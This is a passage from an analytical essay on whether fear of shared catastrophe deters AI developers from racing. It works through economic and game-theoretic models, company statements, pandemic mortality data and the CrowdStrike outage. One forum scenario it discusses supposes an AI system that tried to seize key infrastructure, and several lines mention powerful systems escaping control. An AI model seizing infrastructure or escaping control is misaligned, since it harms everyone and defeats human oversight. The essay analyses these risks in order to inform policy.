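The economist Charles Jones has studied a similar trade-off, mostly with higher income as the benefit. As Bostrom summarises it, Jones argued in 2016 that people gain less and less from extra consumption as they get richer, while extra years of life stay valuable. A rich society may therefore be better off giving up some growth for safety. In Jones's 2024 model, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction.

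Suppose, in round numbers, that AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and that people value a year of life at six times their yearly consumption. Running the AI for another year then brings a gain of 10% of a year's consumption and an expected loss of 6% (1% of six years' consumption), so the planner in such a model keeps it running. As people get richer, they would give up more consumption for a year of life. The planner stops once they value it at ten times their yearly consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

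If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, the planner stops after 40 years, when incomes have risen about 55-fold and the chance that everyone has died by then is 33%. If each doubling adds only half as much as the previous one, the planner stops after four and a half years, with a 4% risk. The acceptable risk therefore differs by a factor of eight depending on the assumption about how much people enjoy being very rich, which is difficult to measure.

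Jones found that the tolerable risk rises greatly if AI can also reduce mortality. His reasoning may apply to the founders of AI companies, who already have more money than they can easily spend. More wealth should be a poor reason for them to risk their lives, but a much longer life may be a better one, because it is one of the few things they can't already buy.

### Replies to Bostrom

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among the thinkers who most influenced his views on AI, was appalled by the paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that leaving out future generations removes most of what is at stake in extinction, and that Bostrom can't escape responsibility for this by promising another paper. He thinks the calculation is wrong even about people alive today, who care about more than their own years of well-being. He says an ordinary person would probably find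 it absurd to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000. Bostrom doesn't discuss consent, but Häggström thinks anybody taking this gamble should first have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He doesn't require unanimity because that would amount to a ban, which even he considers a bit much.

The objections about consent and future generations are good reasons not to treat the paper as a guide to policy, and Bostrom says that it supports no particular policy on its own. They do less to defend the shared-fate argument, because a selfish developer could leave out future generations and everyone's consent just as Bostrom does. People who don't want to live for centuries would also bear the full risk of the gamble and get little of what the developer wants.

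Häggström's point about what living people want is more damaging. If developers are like the ordinary people he describes, they won't accept anything near a 44% risk for a chance at living 1,400 years. There is little direct evidence either way. Musk has said that even if AI turned out badly, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen", which sounds more like curiosity than a calculation about lifespan. Häggström suspects that glory and ambition mainly drive Amodei. Bostrom has shown that a self-interested person could rationally take a large risk, but not that anyone at an AI company reasons this way.

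The gamble also looks worse if there is another way to live longer. In a variation on his main model, Bostrom says that if people became confident that medicine, without superintelligence, would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to delay the launch for 50 years, since most people could expect to live to see it. He also tries a case where the death rate falls to that of a 20-year-old just as superintelligence becomes available. With a 3% discount rate, the best pause gets longer, but not dramatically. At 1.5% it can get much longer, especially where the danger is still high. He doesn't estimate how likely such medicine is. A developer who only wanted to live longer might do better to fund research on ageing, which doesn't risk killing everyone.

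### Spending safety on capability

Suppose developers do value their lives and hold back for that reason. The economist Phil Trammell shows in *Notes on risk compensation* that they would then take more risks when they feel safer, at least to some extent. For the same reason, drivers would take more care if someone banned seat belts and fitted steering wheels with a metal spike pointing at the driver's chest.

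Trammell imagines a single AI company choosing how capable a system to deploy. Call its capability *C*, and the amount of safety work that people outside the company have done *S*. The chance that everybody survives is *e* to the power of −*C*/*S*, so it falls as capability rises and improves with safety work. If everyone survives, the company gets *C* + *k*, where *k* measures how much better its staff consider life without AI than dying in the catastrophe. If they don't, it gets nothing. The company wants to maximise

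*e^(−C/S) × (C + k)*

and the best choice turns out to be *C* = *S* − *k*, or no deployment at all if *S* is smaller than *k*.

When *k* is 10, a company that does 10 units of safety work deploys nothing, and survival is certain. Its stake in survival deters it, consistent with the shared-fate argument. With 20 units, the company deploys a system of capability 10, and the chance of survival drops to 61%. With 40 units, it deploys a system of capability 30, and the chance drops to 47%. The extra safety work leaves the company better off by its own standards but makes everyone more likely to die. If capability had stayed at 10, 40 units of safety work would have raised the chance of survival to 78%.

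If *k* were zero, meaning that a company's people thought life without AI no better than being dead, the company would choose a system that left a 37% chance of survival, however much safety work anyone did. So valuing one's life makes a company more careful at every level of safety, but it doesn't make the company keep the safety gains that such work provides.

Mistakes make this worse. Suppose there are 20 units of safety work but the company believes there are 40. It deploys at 30, thinking the chance of survival is 47% when it is 22%.

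These percentages aren't forecasts, because the model has only one company and assumes that more capability always brings more benefit. That assumption didn't hold in aviation. Early safety improvements probably increased the number of crashes, because nobody would have flown regularly in something as dangerous as the Wright brothers' prototypes. But once flying was common, pilots had little to gain from flying more recklessly, so further improvements made it much safer. Trammell thinks people usually offset only part of a safety gain by taking more risk, and often only after a delay.

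A commenter on Trammell's post doubted that risk compensation applies to AI yet. It requires people to be holding back a lot because of the danger, and the commenter didn't think AI companies were. If a company is already going as fast as it can, making its systems safer won't make it go any faster. Trammell largely agreed that there wasn't much restraint at the moment, though he thought there was a good chance that would change as the systems became more dangerous. Little restraint would mean that companies aren't cancelling out safety researchers' work by speeding up. It would also count against the shared-fate argument, because companies deterred by a fear of death would be holding back.

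## Does facing the same death stop a race between companies?

Trammell's model contains only one company. Real AI companies have rivals, and if a rival is about to launch an equally dangerous system, a developer who holds back may be just as likely to die as one who launches.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), finance researcher David Tan models two players racing to launch artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. He mostly has the United States and China in mind, but the players could equally be two companies.

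### Why the catastrophe cancels out

The player who launches first is the leader, and the other is the follower. Launching costs *I*. With probability *p* the system is safe and produces a prize worth *V*, of which the follower gets a fraction *S*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe, which costs each player *D*, whoever launched. The expected payoffs are

*leader: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I*

*follower: SpV − (1 − p)D*

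A player deciding whether to launch or let the other go first compares these two lines. Both contain the same expected loss from the catastrophe, (1 − *p*)*D*, so it cancels out. Launching first is better whenever the prize is worth more than

*V_P = I / ((1 − 2S)p)*

and *D* does not appear in this formula. A second threshold gives the point at which launching is worthwhile in itself, compared with nobody launching, which pays zero:

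*V_S = (I + (1 − p)D) / ((1 − S)p)*

Suppose launching costs 1, the system is 90% likely to be safe, the follower gets none of the prize, and each company would lose 100 in a catastrophe. Launching is better than following if the prize is worth more than 1.11, but the leader can expect a net gain only if it is worth more than 12.2. If the prize is worth 5, the leader can expect to lose 6.5 and the follower 10. Both would prefer that nobody launched, but each would rather launch than let the other do it.

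If the catastrophe is ten times worse (*D* = 1,000), the second threshold rises to 112 and the first stays at 1.11. With a prize of 5, the leader now expects to lose 96.5 and the follower 100, so launching first is still better by the same 3.5.

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". His condition for this region to exist depends on the value of the prize, but his equations imply that the region exists whenever *D* is greater than *SI*/((1 − 2*S*)(1 − *p*)). If the follower gets nothing, any loss from a catastrophe is enough for it to exist. If the follower gets a tenth of the prize, *D* has to exceed 1.25 in the example. Tan also writes the region's width as *V_P* − *V_S*, which is negative, when it should be *V_S* − *V_P*.

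Neither slip affects his conclusion that the region widens as *D* grows. In this model, a worse catastrophe doesn't cause extra launches, but it means more of the launches that happen leave both players worse off than if nobody had launched.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

In his 2019 interview, Shah rejected the comparison with nuclear deterrence because an AI catastrophe would hit whoever caused it. Tan rejects it too, but he thinks the difference makes the AI race more dangerous. In his version of a nuclear standoff, a country that doesn't strike survives, so waiting is worth about zero and no terms cancel when the two choices are compared. Striking first is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*)/*p*, where *p* is now the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used.

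With the figures above, that threshold is 12.2, and it rises to 112 when *D* is 1,000. If the enemy could almost certainly hit back, so that *p* is only 1%, the threshold is 10,000 when *D* is 100.

Hunter Ash, who opposes an AI treaty, makes a similar point, quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post that argues against him. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but Ash says that if the pessimists are right about superintelligence, making it and firing it "are the same action". A country that waited for its rival to launch could not retaliate.

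But Tan's contrast also depends on assuming that the nuclear rival holds its fire if the other side does, while the AI rival launches regardless. If a developer could trust the AI rival to wait too, waiting would have a payoff of zero, and the threshold for launching would be 12.2 in both cases.

### How much holding back has to help

The catastrophe cancels out exactly only if holding back does nothing for safety. Let *q* be the chance of a safe outcome if the developer holds back. When the follower gets none of the prize, launching is better if the prize exceeds

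*(I + (q − p)D) / p*

The difference *q* − *p* is the "rise in probability" from the first section's inequality, and Tan's main result covers the case where this difference is zero. The table keeps the cost at 1 and the developer's own chance of a safe launch at 90%.

| Chance of a safe outcome if the developer holds back | Prize needed to launch, *D* = 100 | Prize needed to launch, *D* = 1,000 |
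|---|---|---|
| 85% | none | none |
| 89% | none | none |
| 90% | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 91% | 2.22 | 12.2 |
| 95% | 6.67 | 56.7 |
| 100% (nobody launches) | 12.2 | 112 |

If holding back raises the chance of safety from 90% to 95%, a developer who could win a prize worth 5 no longer launches. In the table's 91% row and the rows below it, a worse catastrophe makes developers more cautious, as the shared-fate argument implies.

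Holding back could plausibly help this much. Tan assumes that the chance of safety rises with the time spent on research, quickly at first and then more slowly. Under his formula, raising that chance from 90% to 95% takes about 30% more time. One company's restraint would be enough if it led its rival to spend thirteen months on safety instead of ten, but the rival might instead launch on schedule and take the prize.

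The first two rows describe developers who think their rival is less careful than they are. They see letting the rival launch as more dangerous than launching themselves, so fear of the catastrophe makes them hurry, and a larger *D* makes them hurry more. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium". A developer who gave their own company's launch a 90% chance of being safe and the rival's an 89% chance would launch first even if the prize were worthless. Two rivals can each believe the other is less careful, though at most one of them can be right.

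Tan cites Amodei, Musk and Altman as people who have justified building AI partly by the danger of leaving it to somebody else. Anthropic argues in *When AI Builds Itself* that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up". One forum reader responded by asking which less cautious actors the company meant. The worry could still be correct, since some companies are presumably more careful than others. But it is a problem for the argument that a shared fate discourages racing, because the developers who most fear a catastrophe could have the strongest reason to race.

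### When both sides can hold back

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the American research organisation RAND, reaches a more hopeful result. In its model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The first to get AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If just one accelerates, the other wins only with probability *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss *c*.

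When the other country is holding back, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) but loses *c*. If *c* is larger than the gain, holding back is the better choice. It is then stable for both countries to hold back, because neither can do better by accelerating alone.

If coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a country that holds back alone has a 20% chance of winning, then a country gains 24 by accelerating while its rival holds back. With a shared loss of 40, one country's expected payoffs are as follows.

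| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60 | −4 |
| Accelerate | 44 | 20 |

A country should hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, and race if it expects its rival to race. In the right-hand column, the rival has already brought the shared harm on both of them, so the country suffers it whether or not it races, as in Tan's model. Mutual racing therefore stays stable however large the harm is. Tan says that Abraham and colleagues describe the situation before a race begins, whereas he assumes that the opponent is already accelerating. The two results are compatible, and which one applies depends largely on what each side expects of the other.

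If the shared cost were only 10, accelerating would be better whatever the rival did, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the RAND report's title. The philosophy teacher who wrote the forum post quoting Ash argues that AI isn't a prisoner's dilemma if the danger is large enough, and calculates that holding back is the best response to a rival's restraint once the probability of disaster exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm from disaster. This threshold is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Amodei's and Musk's estimates of the probability reach both thresholds.

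A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* objected that winning could be worth far more to someone who hoped it would let them escape ageing. Bostrom analyses this gamble. If winning were as good as disaster was bad, the chance of disaster would have to exceed 50% to deter that person from racing.

Abraham and colleagues also assume that one country racing is as dangerous as two, though they acknowledge that a second racer might add to the danger. In the example, if a second racer added more than 24 to the shared cost, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced. This could apply to AI companies if any one of several powerful systems might escape control, but not if the first system launched determines the outcome, as Tan assumes.

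In a longer version of the RAND model, the countries choose repeatedly between racing and holding back until AGI arrives, and earn ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. Each can hold back as long as the other does, and threaten to race permanently if the other races. This threat can prevent a race even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided that holding back together earns more in the meantime than racing together and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. When AGI looks close, the threat is weaker because the countries have little future cooperation left to lose. Each side must also be able to tell whether the other is racing.

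### The most reckless company

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models how careful competitors would be, rather than whether they would launch. Each player chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but beyond some unknown level they cause a catastrophe that kills all the players. The loosest restrictions any player chooses determine the danger for everyone.

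All the companies end up equally reckless. A company more careful than its most reckless rival would reduce its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it would loosen its restrictions until it matched that rival. But if a company already among the most reckless went further, it would increase the danger to everyone, including itself. The wish to survive therefore restrains companies somewhat here, unlike in Tan's main result.

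Facing the same death may not be enough to stop a race. In Polborn's numerical example, two companies value winning at a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe, and a company that loosens its restrictions 10% more than its rival has about a 95% chance of winning. The chance of catastrophe is then 42%. It would fall to 7% if the same 10% gave only a 57% chance of winning, or if the companies instead valued winning at a hundredth of what they would lose. These are the least dangerous stable outcomes, and complete recklessness is always stable too.

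In Polborn's model, more competitors make the outcome safer. The risk falls from 42% with two companies to 32% with five and 21% with ten. With more competitors, getting slightly ahead is less likely to win the prize, but dying in a catastrophe is just as bad for each player. More competitors had the opposite effect among the hometown factories because pollution from all the plants adds up, whereas in Polborn's model the danger comes only from the boldest company.

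A single company with nobody to beat would take no risk. Once there is a race, adding competitors lowers the risk only if the newcomers are no more reckless than the others, because the company that cares most about winning determines how much risk everyone takes. Suppose two companies each value winning at a hundredth of what they would lose in a catastrophe, which gives a 7% risk. If a third joins and values winning at a tenth of its loss, the risk rises to 39%. Ten companies are presumably more likely than two to include one like that, so the number of competitors could well matter less than how much they value winning.

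### Would a company stop if it were sure?

One forum writer thinks AI companies would leave the race, whatever their rivals did, if every decision-maker believed that continuing meant almost certain death. In the writer's imagined scenario, an AI system has already tried and failed to seize key infrastructure. Before a final training run, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tells the board of its parent company, Alphabet, that continuing would mean almost certain death. The directors believe him, and the writer expects them to drop out rather than kill themselves.

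Tan's equations support this when death is nearly certain, but for a different reason. A company gets the prize only if its AI turns out to be safe, so when the risk is high enough, the expected prize is smaller than the cost of launching. With a prize of 5 and a cost of 1, the leader stops once the chance of disaster passes 80%. Most estimates in the previous section are far below that. The writer also doubts that directors will ever see so clearly what they are about to do.

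Scientists on the Manhattan Project faced a similar question in 1942, when they worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the ocean. Polborn quotes Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, as saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery "than to run a chance of drawing the final curtain on mankind". Compton decided to stop if the chance was more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the project continued.

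Compton also thought he was in a race, against Germany, yet his limit was thousands of times stricter than the risks many AI developers say they are running. This is some evidence that a shared danger can restrain people in a race. But nobody found out whether he would have stopped, because the estimated risk was below his limit. Polborn calls the idea of such a precise estimate "pure fantasy". Designers of an early hydrogen bomb misjudged one of the isotopes in its fuel, so the explosion was two and a half times as powerful as they had calculated.

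### Whether company heads think anyone can stop

David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the Université de Montréal who initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk, told a Canadian parliamentary committee in early 2026 that the chief executives of AI companies were "desperate" because they were a few years away from building something that scared them. He said they want something to defuse the race but generally "don't believe that's possible". Krueger also told the committee that it was false to call the race inevitable (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*).

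Krueger thinks this is a mistake, because very few suppliers make the advanced chips AI needs, and governments could cut off access to them. He also said that the companies wanted to make a lot of money, and that some people in the industry would like AI to replace humanity. Someone who wants this would have little fear of extinction, and in Polborn's model a single such competitor could make everyone else reckless.

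Krueger wants governments to halt the race and is describing other people's beliefs, but the companies' later statements mostly fit his account. In a June 2026 statement reported in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*, OpenAI called for an international organisation that could slow development when necessary. Willison (2026) reports that 1,324 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a letter in July asking the US government to support an international effort on pacing AI. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

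In a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*, Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A player in the RAND model should behave this way when the shared harm is large. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a slowdown enforced on everyone, so we can't tell from the statement whether Anthropic would keep to a pause if it could get away with cheating. Anthropic also gives up little by making the offer while nobody has a system for verifying a pause.

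Companies have sometimes paused without waiting for their rivals. After a security breach involving the AI platform Hugging Face, Altman said OpenAI had to stop training its own models temporarily. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they have slowed development over safety concerns and resumed after adding safeguards, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*. Tan predicts that such warnings will have little effect on the race, since they mostly change people's beliefs about *D*. But these pauses suggest that a frightening incident can have some effect, at least when a company can pause briefly without losing the race.

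In Tan's analysis, a company that can verify that its rivals are far from launching can wait until launching is worthwhile in itself. Near the end of the race, however, a company that sees a rival about to launch may rush out an unsafe system of its own. Better monitoring could therefore make the final stage more dangerous, unless the company that comes second can also expect to benefit.

### A penalty before the disaster

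One way to provide that is for the winner to share the prize. In the first example, the two thresholds are equal if the follower is sure of getting about 48% of it. A company would then want to launch first only when launching was worthwhile at all. But the follower would have to trust a rival that had just won overwhelming power to share it.

Tan's other remedy is to give the leader a loss that the follower doesn't share. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a race in which a reckless company that causes a disaster loses its prize, but its rival isn't directly harmed. In this model, a high enough risk of disaster can make companies work safely, and a regulator that is good at catching unsafe work makes them do so at lower risks too.

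In Tan's model, a liability that only the leader has to pay doesn't cancel out, so it raises the prize needed to make launching first worthwhile. If the leader owes an extra 10 when the system turns out to be unsafe, that prize rises from 1.11 to 2.22. If the leader owes 200, twice each player's loss from the catastrophe, it rises to 23.3, the point at which launching is worthwhile after counting both players' losses. Tan accepts that nobody could put up twice the loss from global ruin, and even this figure counts only the two players' losses.

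After an extinction, nobody would be alive to pay or collect a penalty, so Tan wants it to apply before any disaster. The company would deposit the money in advance with an independent custodian and lose it by launching without an independent safety certificate, even if the system later proved safe. The deposit could also be smaller than the penalty in his equation. There, the company pays the 200 only if the system fails, which happens one time in ten in the example, so a deposit of 20 that it was certain to lose would deter it just as much.

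## How far would an engineered pandemic or an attack on infrastructure reach developers?

Most AI developers would probably survive an engineered pandemic or a long blackout, so they have less to fear for themselves than they do from human extinction. A pandemic could still kill some of them. An attack on electricity or banking would mainly hurt their businesses. After either disaster, unlike after extinction, there would still be courts, regulators and customers who could punish a careless company.

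### Who died of COVID-19

The last pandemic gives some idea of how well people like AI developers can protect themselves. Matthay, Duchowny and colleagues (2022), in *Occupation and Educational Attainment Characteristics Associated With COVID-19 Mortality*, studied California, where several leading AI companies have their headquarters. They used death records to find the education and usual occupation of the 14,783 residents aged 18 to 65 who died of COVID-19 up to February 12, 2021, and compared them with survey data on all 25 million Californians of that age. The rates below are the deaths in each group divided by its population, not adjusted for age.

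| Californians aged 18 to 65 | COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 148 |
| Job that can't be done from home | 79 |
| Everyone | 59 |
| Job that can be done from home | 30 |
| Job in the best-paid fifth | 25 |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 17 |

Most AI developers would belong to all three of the safest groups: people with a degree, people in the top fifth of earners, and people with non-essential jobs that can be done remotely. After adjusting for age, birthplace and region, Matthay and colleagues estimated that 43% fewer people would have died if everyone had faced the same risk as people in all three groups.

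Death records don't show whether someone was working from home when they caught the virus. People in well-paid jobs also tend to have better health and less crowded homes, so remote work doesn't explain all of their lower risk. This matters little for judging developers' exposure, because they usually have those other advantages too. A Swedish register study, *COVID-19 mortality across occupations and secondary risks for elderly individuals*, compared other workers with skilled staff in IT, economics and administration, who are about the closest match to AI developers in such data. Taxi and bus drivers were more than four times as likely to die of COVID-19. After adjusting for education, income and country of birth, they were only 1.41 times as likely, so most of the gap was associated with social position rather than driving.

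Californian deaths up to February 2021 occurred before most working-age people could get a vaccine. In another pandemic, developers could probably also get early treatment through private doctors or contacts in the drug industry, in addition to the advantages in the table.

The man in the earlier example valued his life at $1 billion and stood to earn $100 million from a risky step. Suppose the step adds one percentage point to the chance of another pandemic like COVID-19, in which he has the same risk of dying as Californians in the best-paid fifth of jobs did. His expected loss is about $2,500, so fear for his own life would hardly affect the decision. He might also worry about his parents, since COVID-19 was far more dangerous to the old.

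### When staying at home stops working

An engineered pathogen could be much deadlier. Californians in the best-paid jobs died at 43% of the average rate. If developers kept that advantage in a pandemic that killed one person in ten, each would have a 4.3% chance of dying, and the expected loss in the example would rise to about $430,000. If the disease killed half of humanity, the loss would be about $2.2 million. Both sums are small next to $100 million, although hardly anyone would feel safe with a 4.3% chance of dying.

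Developers might lose this advantage in a deadlier pandemic, because their safety during COVID-19 depended on other people going to work. In *Disparities in COVID-19 fatalities among working Californians*, Cummings, Beckman and colleagues (2022) report that at least 4.7 million Californians, a quarter of the workforce, kept working in person. They estimate that COVID-19 killed 78 in every 100,000 workers in farming, fishing and forestry in 2020, compared with 30 in every 100,000 workers overall. Most farm workers kept working at that level of risk. If the risk were a hundred times higher, many would presumably refuse, and a software engineer at home would soon need food that nobody was picking or delivering. Someone rich enough could stockpile supplies, but would still depend on the people who run the water and power systems.

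People also have to know about a disease before they can hide from it. COVID-19 arrived early in Massachusetts, where healthcare support workers such as nursing assistants had the highest death rate of any occupational group, nearly three times the average. In California, where deaths peaked in December 2020, healthcare workers died at or below the average rate for all workers. Cummings and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that by then hospitals understood the disease better and had more protective equipment. If a pathogen spread slowly and caused no obvious illness for months, developers could catch it at the office before anyone knew to send them home, and money would then help them only if a treatment existed.

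Depending on the pathogen, developers could face almost no danger from a pandemic or nearly as much as they would from an extinction event. The shared-fate argument is strongest for the worst pathogens, which are presumably also the hardest to make.

### What AI leaders say they fear

Axios journalists regularly ask AI leaders in private which risk worries them most. Almost all of them name a killer pathogen that spreads too silently, widely and quickly to stop, according to Axios' July 2026 column *Behind the Curtain*. The column calls this plausible rather than likely, and doesn't say how many people the journalists asked. It also cites a recent survey in which researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and similar capabilities at 12% by 2030.

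A private answer is better evidence of fear than a press release, though someone talking to a reporter can expect the answer to become public in some form. It also isn't clear whether these leaders are afraid for themselves. They might fear for millions of strangers, or for their company if investigators found that a mass murderer had used its chatbot. They may also find it easier to name a pathogen as a danger than an AI takeover, because the culprit would be someone else and other people can do much of the prevention.

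A month earlier, five of the industry's leaders had asked for this kind of prevention in an open letter dated June 4, 2026. They were Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman (who runs Microsoft AI) and Alexandr Wang (Meta's AI chief). The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that helped to organise the letter, reproduces it in full in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Scientists can order custom-made DNA online, and the signatories wanted American legislators to require suppliers to check each order for dangerous sequences, verify that the customer is legitimate and keep records so that investigators could trace anything the checks missed. They also wanted the rules to cover the machines that make DNA. They called on Congress to act in its current session and suggested that states consider requirements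 too.

They did not ask for any new rules on AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), reporting on the letter for Fortune, described the danger as one the companies' "own technology has helped create". DNA suppliers and their customers would pay for the proposed checks. People from some of those suppliers signed too, including the chief executive of Twist Bioscience. Many of the largest suppliers already screen orders voluntarily, so a legal requirement would mainly burden their less careful competitors.

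Signing required almost no sacrifice from the AI companies, so it tells us little about how much they would give up to avoid a pandemic. Even a tiny survival stake would be reason enough to sign, as would a wish to look responsible. Signing also didn't require any particular fear of AI. The letter describes the evidence on current AI systems and biological threats as "genuinely mixed" and says the case for screening doesn't depend on any view of AI. One signatory, the Princeton researcher Sayash Kapoor, is well known for arguing that AI is a normal technology.

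A more favourable reading is that a developer trying to stay alive might well choose this campaign over withholding a model, because lobbying for DNA screening may lower the risk more. If one company withholds its model, a would-be attacker can use another company's, but a check on DNA orders applies whichever model the attacker used.

### Safeguards on the models

Companies have also spent money on safeguards for their own models. According to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks that year for managing the risks of more capable systems.

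Most of these measures were voluntary, so regulation alone can't explain this. But Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions were starting to turn such practices into law, and a company may adopt a practice early because it expects a rule or hopes to avoid a stricter one. Reputation is another likely motive, since a company whose model had helped to cause an epidemic would be badly damaged even if none of its employees caught the disease.

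Concern for other people, and for the company's reputation and legal position, seems to be enough to make AI developers build safeguards against misuse. If they were mainly protecting their own lives, they should care much more about contagious diseases than about weapons with only local effects. But companies commonly put chemical weapons in the same category as biological ones, even though a chemical attack in a distant city would not endanger anyone at their headquarters. They also try to stop their models from helping with fraud and child abuse, which threaten developers' lives even less. Developers may fear infection as well, but that fear isn't needed to explain the safeguards.

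The companies also released the models after failing to show that they were harmless. They added safeguards instead of waiting for that evidence, which may have been sensible if the safeguards were good. But the releases suggest that whatever fear the companies felt did not stop them from launching on a commercial timetable.

One company's safeguards don't bind anyone else. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the trained numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can run it on their own computers and retrain it to drop its refusals. Axios notes that such use happens in private, outside any regulatory regime, but that the leading closed models are much more likely to have the computing power needed to create something new. A careful company can therefore keep the most dangerous help away from attackers for as long as it stays ahead of the open models. If an equally capable open-weight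 model appears a year later, the company's restraint will have delayed attackers' access to that help by a year. The delay would be useful because governments could introduce DNA screening or stockpile protective equipment in that time, but it wouldn't remove the risk.

An engineered pandemic could also infect the people who publish open-weight models, so if the fear of dying were a reliable deterrent, it should restrain them as much as it restrains their closed competitors. Some of them presumably think their models add little to what an attacker could already find, which is reasonable while the evidence is mixed. Others may expect somebody else to publish a similar model anyway. Both groups could be wrong, and the shared danger doesn't restrain either of them.

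### What an attack on infrastructure would cost them

AI companies' data centres need a large and constant supply of electricity, and most need cooling. Customers reach the models over the internet and pay through banks and card networks. Backup generators can cover a short power failure, and a company with data centres in several regions could keep serving customers if one region's grid failed. But a long national blackout or a failure of the payment system would stop most of the company's income while its rent, wages and debts still fell due.

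Developers themselves would be much safer than their companies. People die in blackouts when medical equipment fails or clean water runs out, and a developer in intensive care could be one of them. But a healthy person with money can install batteries, go somewhere with power, or pay for a private clinic. These protections would fail only if the attack disabled a whole country for months, and then developers would face the same shortages as everyone else.

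AI can cause damage like this without a hostile user. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, expects damaging AI incidents to become a normal part of business, because companies are adding unpredictable agents to systems that are already complex and tightly connected. An agent is an AI system that can act without a person approving each action. Jackson compares AI incidents to fires, which may start with one careless person and spread to the neighbours. A company can therefore be harmed by a rival's mistake, so all companies have some interest in better safety across the industry.

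Jackson mainly argues, though, that a firm able to withstand such incidents could overtake competitors that developed or adopted AI sooner. He wants companies to invest in resilience, which is good advice for each of them. But a resilient company is less exposed to an attack, so it also has less reason to prevent one on everyone else. A company with its own power supply might even gain from a crisis that put two rivals out of business.

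Selling protection is a more obvious way to gain. CrowdStrike (2026), an American cybersecurity firm, announced in August that it had just had its best quarter ever. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, said "the Mythos moment" had persuaded the mass market that AI needs security, apparently referring to the alarm over the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos models. He called securing AI "the largest market opportunity in our history". CrowdStrike doesn't build the leading AI models, but the companies that do can sell to the same worried customers, because a model that finds a weakness for an attacker can also find it for the system's owner.

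Most of this money comes from the threat of an attack, so a company can earn it even if no catastrophe happens. It therefore belongs mainly on the right-hand side of the inequality from the first section, as part of the private benefit of building a model that is good at hacking. A catastrophe could bring in further orders, provided that customers could still pay and didn't blame the seller. CrowdStrike's history suggests that customers can be quite forgiving.

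### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon security software crashed more than 8 million Windows computers, according to Fortune (2024). The failure grounded flights, closed businesses and disrupted hospitals and banks. It was an accident, and no AI model caused it. But it is a rare case in which one technology company interrupted essential services in many places at once, and anyone can compare the company's losses with those of its customers.

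Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) gives the best-known estimate of the customers' losses. Parametrix, which insures businesses against outages, counted the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies except Microsoft. The outage hit about a quarter of them. Healthcare companies lost $1.9 billion, banks $1.1 billion, and six airlines $860 million. Parametrix expected insurance to cover no more than 10–20% of the total, which would leave the customers with at least $4.3 billion. Worldwide losses must be higher, because the estimate leaves out smaller firms, foreign firms, and people who missed a flight or a medical appointment.

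CrowdStrike's own costs were much smaller. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in the annual report it filed in March 2026, puts its costs from the incident at $60 million in the first financial year and $118 million in the second, after allowing for insurance. In the following six months, the company recorded another $3.6 million, because a net recovery of $14.5 million in the second quarter offset most of the first quarter's costs. The total for the two years after the outage is about $181 million, or 3.4% of Parametrix's estimate.

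This figure excludes some of the company's losses. CrowdStrike gave customers special packages to keep their business, its share price fell sharply after the outage, and some customers may have left. But lasting damage to sales is hard to find. By July 2026 its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions, had reached $5.84 billion, 25% more than a year earlier.

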